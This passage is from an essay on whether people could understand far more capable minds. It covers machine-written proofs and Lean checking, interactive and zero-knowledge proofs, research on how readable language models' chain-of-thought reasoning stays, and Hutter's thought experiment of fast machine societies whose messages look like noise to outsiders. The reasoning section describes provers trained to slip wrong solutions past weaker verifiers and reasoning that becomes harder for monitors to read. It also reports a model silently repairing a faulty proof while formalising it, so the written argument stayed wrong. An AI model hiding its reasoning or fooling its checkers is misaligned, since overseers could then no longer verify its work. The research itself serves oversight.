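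### Questions nobody can ask

Dennett's reply works best for questions that people can already state. David Wolpert (2022), a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, asks what we could ever find out about things we can't conceive of. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, can't conceive of a question. Similarly, there may be something as far beyond our questions and answers as those are beyond the paramecium's swimming. We wouldn't be puzzled by it, just as monkeys aren't puzzled by electrons.

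Wolpert starts from evolution. Thinking uses a lot of energy, and we evolved the mental abilities that improved survival and reproduction enough to make up for it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if those abilities also equipped us to understand everything.

He then asks whether our greatest aids share our limits. All the mathematics people have written consists of finite strings of symbols, like ordinary language, and we may find this natural only because our minds work that way. Theorists of computing have described machines more powerful than any ordinary computer. The first could tell whether any ordinary program will ever finish running, a second could do the same for programs written for the first, and so on without end. A clerk with unlimited paper couldn't imitate even the first. If the universe contained a mind with the power of such a machine, Deutsch's premise about hardware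 would be false.

There is no evidence that such machines can exist. Wolpert's evolutionary argument doesn't need them, but like Rees's it depends on a comparison with simpler creatures. Deutsch can reply that paramecia and dogs never made the jump, so we can't infer our limits from theirs. Nobody can give an example of something people can't conceive of, because giving one would require conceiving of it. So it is almost impossible for people to confirm Wolpert's claim, but their failure to find examples is not evidence against it.

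The Santa Fe Institute reports that Wolpert ends with two possible ways past the limits of human understanding. People might meet an alien intelligence, or build a computer that could investigate what its makers can't comprehend.

### Creating better philosophers

The philosopher Walker had already made a similar proposal, which was to create beings who are better at philosophy than humans. Philosophers have often hoped for a complete understanding of reality, but humans, as evolved apes, may be unable to reach it. The more usual responses are to deny the gap between this goal and human ability, to accept a more modest goal or to carry on regardless.

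Walker considers selective breeding and thinking computers, but his main example is genetic engineering. By his figures, an ape of our size would have a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, while ours is about 1,300. He imagines a primate with a brain of 2,200 and proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that it would exceed us in intelligence by as much as we exceed chimpanzees. He suggests starting the experiments with rats. Each increase is 900 cubic centimetres, so the hypothesis looks reasonable if absolute size is what matters. But the human brain is more than three times the size of the ape's, while the imagined brain is only about 1.7 times the size of ours. Walker admits that there is no scale for measuring such gaps between species and that size may not be what matters. Patel puts the correlation between skull size and IQ among people at only about 0.3.

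Walker also tries to describe what the new minds might have that we lack. An adult can restate everything a five-year-old says, but the child's language can't express everything an adult says. Donald Davidson, who argued that all languages can be translated into one another, set aside such one-way cases. We can translate vervet monkeys' different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes into English, but those calls can't express quantum physics. Walker suggests that superior minds might use a "hyperlanguage" that exceeds our languages as ours exceed the monkeys' calls.

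Walker's example of a truth that no human could conceive is less convincing. It is a theory of the universe with 10^54 separate starting conditions. It is too long for anyone to hold in mind, but Deutsch would count that as a limit of memory. A hyperlanguage would be a real counterexample to Deutsch, if one could exist. Walker argues for one by analogy, and the analogy fails if human language is already universal in the way Deutsch believes.

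Deutsch and Walker agree more about what people should do than about what people are. Both would welcome additions to the human mind, and Deutsch regards any machine that could create explanations as a person. If Walker's new philosophers explained consciousness to each other, Deutsch could say that people had understood it. People with ordinary brains would still have to ask the new philosophers for an explanation and see whether it made sense.

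## Mathematical proofs written by machines

A clerk who runs a program by hand can confirm its answer without understanding it. Mathematicians have been in a similar position since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border differ. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. Their computer then spent more than 1,000 hours confirming that no such map could contain any of them. A mathematician can follow the plan of the proof, but has to rely on the machine for the individual cases.

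A 2016 computer proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek is even harder to follow. It concerns triples such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². It shows that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, which a person would need roughly 250,000 years to read. Another program checked it, so there is little doubt about the result, but nobody can explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825. As with the longest wins in chess tablebases, there may be no reason beyond the individual cases.

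In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston argued that people complained about the four-colour proof because they still wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about its correctness had little to do with it. He thought the purpose of mathematicians was to advance human understanding rather than to accumulate theorems, a view he had learned from his own career. In the 1970s he proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the field, expecting him to solve its remaining problems. Outsiders also found his papers hard to learn from. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people how he thought, and that field grew.

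### What Lean confirms

In 2005, Georges Gonthier used a proof checker to confirm the whole proof of the four-colour theorem. This removed most of the doubt about the proof but didn't make it easier to understand why the theorem is true.

The best-known proof checker today is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. A small program at its core accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone could read it. A bug in the core could let an invalid proof through, but the core is small enough for experts to inspect.

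Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A mathematician might ask a machine whether two cubes can add up to a third, as in x³ + y³ = z³, and forget to require that the numbers be greater than zero. The machine could then answer yes, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would accept the proof. Lean's conventions can also mislead a careless reader. For example, Lean defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, so a statement about fractions may not mean what it would in a textbook.

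Reading a theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document in August 2026, with a formal proof of each. Someone who trusts Lean can confirm those results by reading only the formal statements and the definitions they use.

However, Lean doesn't check the written paper that comes with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level mistake. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression actually equals 1. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct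 factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, although the written argument was still wrong.

This happens because an AI system typically revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, without checking whether the reasoning still matches the paper. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by fixing the error or finding another proof.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The same mismatch appears in the most famous machine-written proof so far. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can break down, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026),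 and released a Lean version of the proof alongside the paper.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That is about a century of work for a single agent. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write, which would take a person more than 700 years of nonstop reading to get through. Much of the machines' advantage therefore came from speed and numbers, although this doesn't show that mathematicians would have found the same proof with another century. How much the agents found for themselves is also disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accuse OpenAI of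 using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D in the Clay Institute's formulation, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The proof does not settle whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it, though a reader who saw only the headline might think it did.

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its code. At one point, the paper claims to control one function using four more derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) of another. The matching Lean theorem uses five, so it proves less than the paper claims. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different formulas to limit the effect of pressure, and reach them by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right,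 but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute has described the problem as apparently solved but still wants experts to review the proof.

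Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in every mathematical text, because the task is harder than working out whether any given program will finish running. That rules out a program that translates every text perfectly. Mathematicians can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as these three did, but this is slow.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One exception is a claimed step towards the Riemann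 hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that this step would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others depend on their written arguments, some of which soon failed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the three were withdrawn because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company corrected 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be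 right or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs.

Readers have been harsher about the writing. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that other readers found nonsensical explanations and results that people had already proved. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive, at least about how well the papers he looked at cited other people's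 work.

These complaints are weak evidence that the ideas are beyond people, because the readers had spent only weeks on the proofs and couldn't question the model, which OpenAI hadn't released. Experts took about three years to agree that a human proof, Grigori Perelman's of the Poincaré conjecture, was correct. The proofs can also be written more clearly. People edited the paper on the Riemann hypothesis to make it more readable, OpenAI has promised clearer papers, and researchers have trained other models to write solutions that are easier to check. If specialists still couldn't follow the proofs after years of work with the model's help, a quality gap would become a more likely explanation.

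The social effects resemble those Thurston described. According to Tom's Hardware, Buckmaster says the release wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. More than two dozen Fields medallists have signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a result that bears more directly on ceilings. It concerns puzzles in which each of many variables must be set to yes or no so that a list of conditions is met. Since 1999, most computer scientists have assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI claims that its model found a faster method, and Genewein and colleagues also list a candidate disproof from Anthropic's Claude. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists,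 two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis, are examining OpenAI's proof. If the proof is correct, experts were wrong about a limit in their own field that hundreds of papers relied on.

OpenAI announced at the same time that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so nobody else can check the result yet.

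### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

A checker needs the complete proof to use Lean. In the 1980s, computer scientists discovered that she sometimes needs much less if she can ask random questions.

One example involves graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. With 100 dots there are about 10^158 ways to relabel them, so nobody can try them all. A machine that claims two graphs match can simply show the relabelling. If it claims that they differ, there may be nothing so simple to show. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to test the second claim:

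1. The checker secretly flips a coin and picks graph A for heads or graph B for tails.
2. She relabels its dots at random and shows the machine the result.
3. The machine answers "A" or "B".
4. They repeat this with a new coin flip and a new relabelling each time.

If the graphs really differ, the relabelled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough machine will always get the answer right. If they have the same structure, a relabelled copy of A is exactly as likely to look a certain way as a relabelled copy of B. The machine can then only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is

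(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. Another 20 rounds would reduce it to about one in a trillion.

That limit holds for every possible mind, because the relabelled graph contains no information about which graph the checker picked. But she has to keep the coin flip secret. A machine that could break into her computer, or predict its supposedly random numbers, could pass the test with a false claim.

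After 20 correct answers, the checker has very good evidence that the graphs differ but no idea where they differ. Similarly, if someone in a blind tasting tells two wines apart 20 times in a row, the person pouring can be sure that the wines taste different, even if she can't taste the difference herself.

### Checking a sum nobody could add up

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved a theorem, usually called IP = PSPACE, that shows how far this method can go. IP is the set of claims that a checker with limited time can test by questioning a machine of unlimited power. PSPACE is the set of claims that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Shamir showed that the two sets are the same. For example, nobody could examine every line of play in the board game Hex on a very large board, but a machine able to work out which player can force a win could convince the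 checker of the answer in a conversation of manageable length.

The central trick came from Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, who turned such claims into claims about enormous sums. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each 0 or 1. The machine reports the total of the formula's values over all 10^30 combinations, which are too many for the checker to add up. She asks the machine to sum over only the other 99 variables and give the result as a function of the first, x. In the simplest case, this function is a straight line, and its values at x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to the reported total.

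Suppose the true line is 4x + 3, so the true total is 3 + 7 = 10, but the machine claims 12. It then has to give a false line, such as 6x + 3, because 3 + 9 = 12. The checker picks a random number from a million possibilities, such as 500, and asks the machine to prove the line's value there. The false line gives 3,003 and the true line gives 2,003. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance that she picks a number where they agree is at most one in a million. If they disagree, the machine has to prove another false total, with only 99 variables left.

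After 100 rounds no variables remain, and the checker can calculate the formula's value at her chosen numbers. A false total passes her checks at most about one time in 10,000, and she can make this as unlikely as she wants by choosing numbers from a larger range. Her work is manageable, but on a large enough Hex board, the machine could need longer than the age of the universe to find honest answers by any known method.

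### Proofs that reveal nothing else

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, any map can be coloured with four colours, but only some can be coloured with three. A machine could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has coloured a certain map in red, green and blue while keeping the colouring secret.

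1. The machine swaps the colours at random, so that every red country might become blue, for instance. It then puts each country's colour in a sealed envelope.
2. The checker chooses two neighbouring countries.
3. The machine opens those two envelopes, and the colours must differ.
4. They discard all the envelopes and start again with a new random swap.

If the map has 100 borders and three colours aren't enough, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. The checker therefore has at least a 1% chance of catching the machine in each round, and the machine would get through 1,400 rounds undetected less than one time in a million. If the machine is honest, she sees only two different colours chosen at random in each round. She could have picked two such colours herself, so she learns nothing about how to colour the map.

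Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that the method extends far beyond maps, on the widely held assumption that secure codes exist. Someone could translate the claim "this statement has a Lean proof of at most a million lines" into a claim about colouring a huge map. A machine could then convince every mathematician that it had proved the Riemann hypothesis without showing them how. If OpenAI had a Lean version of its Yang–Mills proof, it could in principle convince the world that the proof exists without releasing any of it.

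A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require a superior mind, since a person who had coloured the map could use the same envelopes. The checker fails to understand because the prover withholds the explanation, so she can't tell whether she could have followed it.

### Questions without a precise statement

All these methods need a claim precise enough for a computer to process. Most questions people would want to ask a smarter mind aren't that precise. If a city council asks whether to build a dam, a machine could prove that, according to certain equations, the wall would withstand a flood of a certain height. It couldn't prove in the same way that the equations fit the river, that the builders will use good concrete, or that the dam is worth flooding the valley for.

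The council could still benefit from splitting up the question. It could have a computer check the part about the wall, send engineers to measure the river, and argue about the valley in public. But the machine's advice would also depend on how it weighed these parts against each other, and no proof checker could confirm that it had weighed them well.

Mathematicians face a milder version of the same problem. They can state their theorems exactly, but not what makes a theorem worth proving or a definition the right one. Hindustan Times reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

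## Language models whose reasoning becomes harder or easier to read

Some mathematicians found OpenAI's manuscripts unintelligible, although the model had written them for people to read. Most current language models also write working notes, mainly for their own use, before they answer a hard question. Researchers call these notes a chain of thought. Asked the price of two adult tickets at £12 and three child tickets at £5, a model might write "2 × 12 = 24, 3 × 5 = 15, 24 + 15 = 39" and then answer £39. The notes help because the model chooses each word based on everything it has written so far, so it can write down a result and use it later.

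People can read these notes too, and may learn from them how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether the notes contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A note that contains only "39" is legible but has poor coverage.

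If more capable models wrote reasoning that was harder to read, this might be early evidence that smarter minds are harder to understand. It would depend on the cause, since reasoning can be hard to read because it is badly written, even if people could understand the ideas in it.

### Rewarding only the answer

Developers improve a model's reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares its final answers with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse the average reward on a problem, which is

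reward = Σ P(z) × P(correct answer | z)

Here z is a chain of thought, P(z) is the probability that the model writes it, and the sum covers every chain the model could write. The formula doesn't depend on how z looks to a person. Suppose one version of a model always writes clear English, another always writes gibberish, and both then give the right answer 80% of the time. Both score 0.8. If the gibberish raised the figure to 81%, training would favour the gibberish.

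Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked solutions word by word. Sullivan and Koller prove that this limits how far the model's writing can drift from human language, while rewarding the model only for correct answers sets no such limit. The proof covers how far training allows the writing to drift, not how far it usually does. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model's starting point, and models start from human text.

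Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can earn, and suggest that readable reasoning may therefore reduce performance. But their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the written reasoning. If people get a sum wrong one time in ten and a model never does, its drift is infinite, even if it explains every step in perfect English. They accept that drift can come from the answers alone, but reply that if people usually fail at a problem, a model that reasoned as people do and still got the right answer would have to be using their words with different meanings. However, a few people might solve the problem and explain it clearly, and the model could learn to write like them.

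### A strong model that has to convince a weak one

Rewarding a language model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those it wrote before training, especially on problems it often got wrong.

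To keep the solutions readable, the researchers made the strong model (the prover) convince a much weaker one (the verifier). They took inspiration from interactive proofs, but this verifier learns from examples and can't guarantee that it will catch a false solution. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems whose answers the researchers knew.
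2. The prover practised two roles. The helpful role rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role rewarded incorrect solutions that convinced it.
3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and started again.

Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, until they did as well as they had with the untrained model's solutions. The prover also became much more accurate than at the start, though less accurate than the version trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. People became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with some design flaws.

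The method worked when the verifier's original training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing as the prover's. When the verifier's had used only a ten-thousandth as much, training with the method became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, although the cause may instead have been poorly chosen settings. If they are right, the method could also fail for people once a machine was far enough ahead of them.

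The 45-second test measured whether people could check the solutions, not whether they could follow them. But the problems were grade-school maths, which most adults can understand, so the unreadable solutions probably contained no idea that people couldn't grasp.

Later researchers have tried to avoid this loss of accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose training one model only to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form a weaker system can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, so making a solution clearer need not make it less accurate. A reader could then check the answer without learning how the solver had found it.

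*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports on training that rewards models for actually using the reasoning they write. On its own, this training raised legibility scores by an average of 1.5 points, while training only for correct answers lowered them by 2.1. A combined method scored 94.1, so these differences are small and the texts were mostly readable.

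### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a larger example. Its model R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions. It did well on difficult tests, but its written reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek dealt with this in its next model, R1. Developers first trained R1 to imitate examples of readable reasoning, including some of R1-Zero's notes that people had filtered and corrected. The developers then added a reward for keeping to one language. People must have been able to follow at least some of R1-Zero's notes to correct them.

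*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, reports a test of the language reward on a smaller model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed under control, and the model did about as well at mathematics but slightly worse at coding.

Reasoning that mixes languages can still be readable, since bilingual people mix languages in conversation. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning continued, models' reasoning reverted to a single language, whichever had dominated their original training text. Someone who asked a question in a less common language might then be unable to read the reasoning, though plenty of other people could.

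### Jose's test and the rerun

Arun Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025) seemed to show that the problem was widespread. Jose tested several reasoning models, including R1 and models from the Qwen family. In the main R1 test, he ran 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought for illegibility. Some of R1's chains of thought were complete gibberish.

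R1 is an open model, so many companies run copies of it for customers. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test using a copy run by a different company.

| | Jose's run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
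| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose's copy was wrong on 78% of the questions where it had written the least readable text, while the other copy was wrong on 48% of them. This suggests that the company running Jose's copy had set it up badly, and that this caused the gibberish.

Jose accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but he still thinks the models made some use of the unreadable text. Sullivan and Koller report that performance fell considerably when he removed the illegible parts. This is compatible with the rerun, because illegible text can help a model more than no text but less than clear reasoning. Across 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall relation between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct.

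The grading is another weak point. Jose had heard from others that GPT-4o gave some high scores to text that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a forum post from April 2026, also describes the limits of using models as graders and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

### Ability and readability in 2026

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. To test legibility without having anyone grade the writing, they gave small models longer and longer portions of each chain and measured how often these helped the small models reach the right answer.

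More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first even though its reasoning was long and repetitive, so a highly accurate model can still write helpful reasoning. The models came from different companies with different training methods, so the correlation doesn't show that ability itself makes reasoning less helpful.

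Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school maths problems, rewarding them only for their final answers in some runs and training them by imitation in others. They cut the solutions short and had other models guess the final answer from the reasoning, without seeing the question. For two of the three models, answer-only rewards made the answer harder to guess, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. One of these models reasoned about the cost of a dog when the question was about the cost of grooming it.

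The third model, from the Qwen family, showed almost no difference. Before training, it already solved about 60% of the problems, while the others solved fewer than 10%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to learn something new, not when training brings out an ability it already has. If so, drift is most likely on the hardest problems, where developers most want progress. But the conclusion depends on one model out of three, and all three were far smaller than today's leading models.

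OpenAI's o3 model produced the strangest published reasoning, including phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours* reports that models from many other companies, including some more capable than o3, write much more readable reasoning. Another replies that those companies may have trained the reasoning to look readable, and that outsiders usually can't tell. Both points are fair, so comparing companies can't settle whether reasoning becomes unreadable by default.

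The same discussion quotes figures from the testing organisation Apollo Research on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex. About 0.55% of its reasoning was in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

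### Three explanations of unreadable text

A model's notes might be unreadable because nothing in its training rewarded clarity, because it uses an efficient shorthand, or because they express ideas that people can't grasp. These explanations lead to different predictions.

If reasoning becomes hard to read because models have no incentive to be clear, rewarding clarity should make it readable again with little loss of performance. DeepSeek's language reward did roughly this, and so did Kirchner and colleagues' training, though with a larger loss. Separate training runs should also drift in different directions, and Sullivan and Koller found this in the two models that drifted. Copies from separate runs that rewarded only the answer were worse at guessing answers from each other's reasoning than copies trained by imitation were.

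If hard-to-read reasoning is shorthand, it should be shorter than ordinary writing, and someone who learned the abbreviations should be able to read it. Many developers reportedly penalise long chains of thought, which favours abbreviation. GPT-OSS-120B fits this explanation, since its notes are fairly short, contain little repetition and give weaker models little help. But o3 repeats words for no obvious benefit, and the solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment became longer as they became less readable. Hutter raises the possibility that imagined minds could use a perfectly efficient code, which would look like random noise to an outsider. Nothing published so far comes close to that.

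Most of the evidence suggests that the unreadable parts of the notes do not express ideas beyond human understanding. If they did, they should appear where models solve problems that defeat people, and rewriting should not make them clear. But unreadable text has appeared on grade-school maths, and in Jose's R1 test, 42 of the 60 least readable chains led to wrong answers. Odd words are more common in o3's notes on hard science questions than in tests of whether it schemes against its developers, but people had already answered those science questions.

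A lack of incentive is therefore the best-supported explanation, and shorthand probably explains some cases. Nobody has properly tested the third explanation, because these experiments used problems that people can solve. Machine-written proofs of results that people had tried and failed to prove would be a better test.

### What a model can put into words

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that current models can do useful computation that leaves no readable trace in their text. A model's written chain of thought can therefore be fully legible and still omit much of how the model reached its answer.

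In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which parts of a model's internal activity the model can put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each stage of processing, a model represents what it is working on as a long list of numbers. For each word in its vocabulary, the researchers calculated how small changes in these numbers would affect the model's chance of writing that word, immediately or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to find the pattern of activity that generally makes the word more likely.

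The researchers could then see which patterns were present and replace one with another. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of a model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

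Only about 25 of these patterns were meaningfully active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. They typically made up only 6% to 7% of the model's representation of a single concept, but this small part largely determined what the model reported. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. Replacing this part of the item's representation with the same part of another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Replacing the other 93% or so did this only 5% of the time.

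When the researchers removed the most active word patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

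Much of the 90% or more of internal activity outside these patterns seems to handle routine work such as grammar, so it does not make up 90% of the model's reasoning. People also speak grammatically without being able to say how they do it, but linguists have worked out many of the rules by studying speech.

Nothing in the study suggests that this activity becomes harder to put into words as models become more capable. When the researchers asked models to keep a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, larger models tended to do better, and the concept appeared among the word patterns.

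In its basic form, the method finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. This matters for the third explanation because some of the remaining activity may represent ideas that would take a phrase or a paragraph to express. The method would also miss any concept that no human language can express, so it can't show whether Claude has such concepts.

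## Imagined minds that people could no longer follow

Nobody has yet found a real machine with a concept that people can't grasp, so the argument that people couldn't understand a far higher intelligence rests mainly on thought experiments. Writers have imagined a society of very fast machines, a world where nobody's mind grows past the age of nine, humans who work for ants, and a computer that gives lectures and then stops talking.

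### A machine society that looks like noise

Hutter imagines a society of minds that run as software, whom he calls insiders, and ordinary people who watch them, whom he calls outsiders. In one version, the insiders keep turning a fixed amount of matter into better computers, so their lives speed up while the outsiders' don't. For a while, the outsiders can record what happens and replay it slowly, but they fall further and further behind. If the insiders live a million times faster, what they do in one of the outsiders' days takes about 2,700 years to watch at a normal pace. Eventually the outsiders' instruments are too slow to record the details and can measure only rough physical properties such as heat. Hutter doubts that anyone would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

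The gap described so far is one of speed. Hutter adds that if people were close to an upper limit on intelligence, which he doubts, they could understand what was happening by replaying recordings slowly, for as long as they could make the recordings.

He also uses the mathematics of compression to explain why even a good recording might mean nothing to the outsiders. Suppose a desert weather station sends a 1 for each day with rain and a 0 for each day without, and it rains on one day in 100. A thousand days take 1,000 bits, nearly all of them 0s, and a stranger who intercepted the signal would soon notice the pattern. The station could save bits by using short labels for common stretches of weather and long labels for rare ones. The best possible code needs an average of about 81 bits for the same thousand days, and those bits look like coin tosses. If they had a pattern, such as more 1s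 than 0s, a better code could use it to shorten the message further.

Hutter suggests that a society of advanced minds might look more and more like noise from outside, because they would have good reasons to compress what they store and send.

But this argument covers only the messages that insiders send each other, not what they say to people. Even those messages may sound like noise only because the listener lacks the code. A compressed folder of family photographs also looks random, but anyone with the right program can open it. Encryption makes much of today's internet traffic look random too, although a lot of it is shopping and casual conversation.

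Real minds would also compress their messages imperfectly. No program can find the shortest description of every message, for the same reason that no program can calculate the weights AIXI needs. One wrong bit can also spoil the rest of a fully compressed message, so engineers put some repetition back in, which an outsider could in principle detect.

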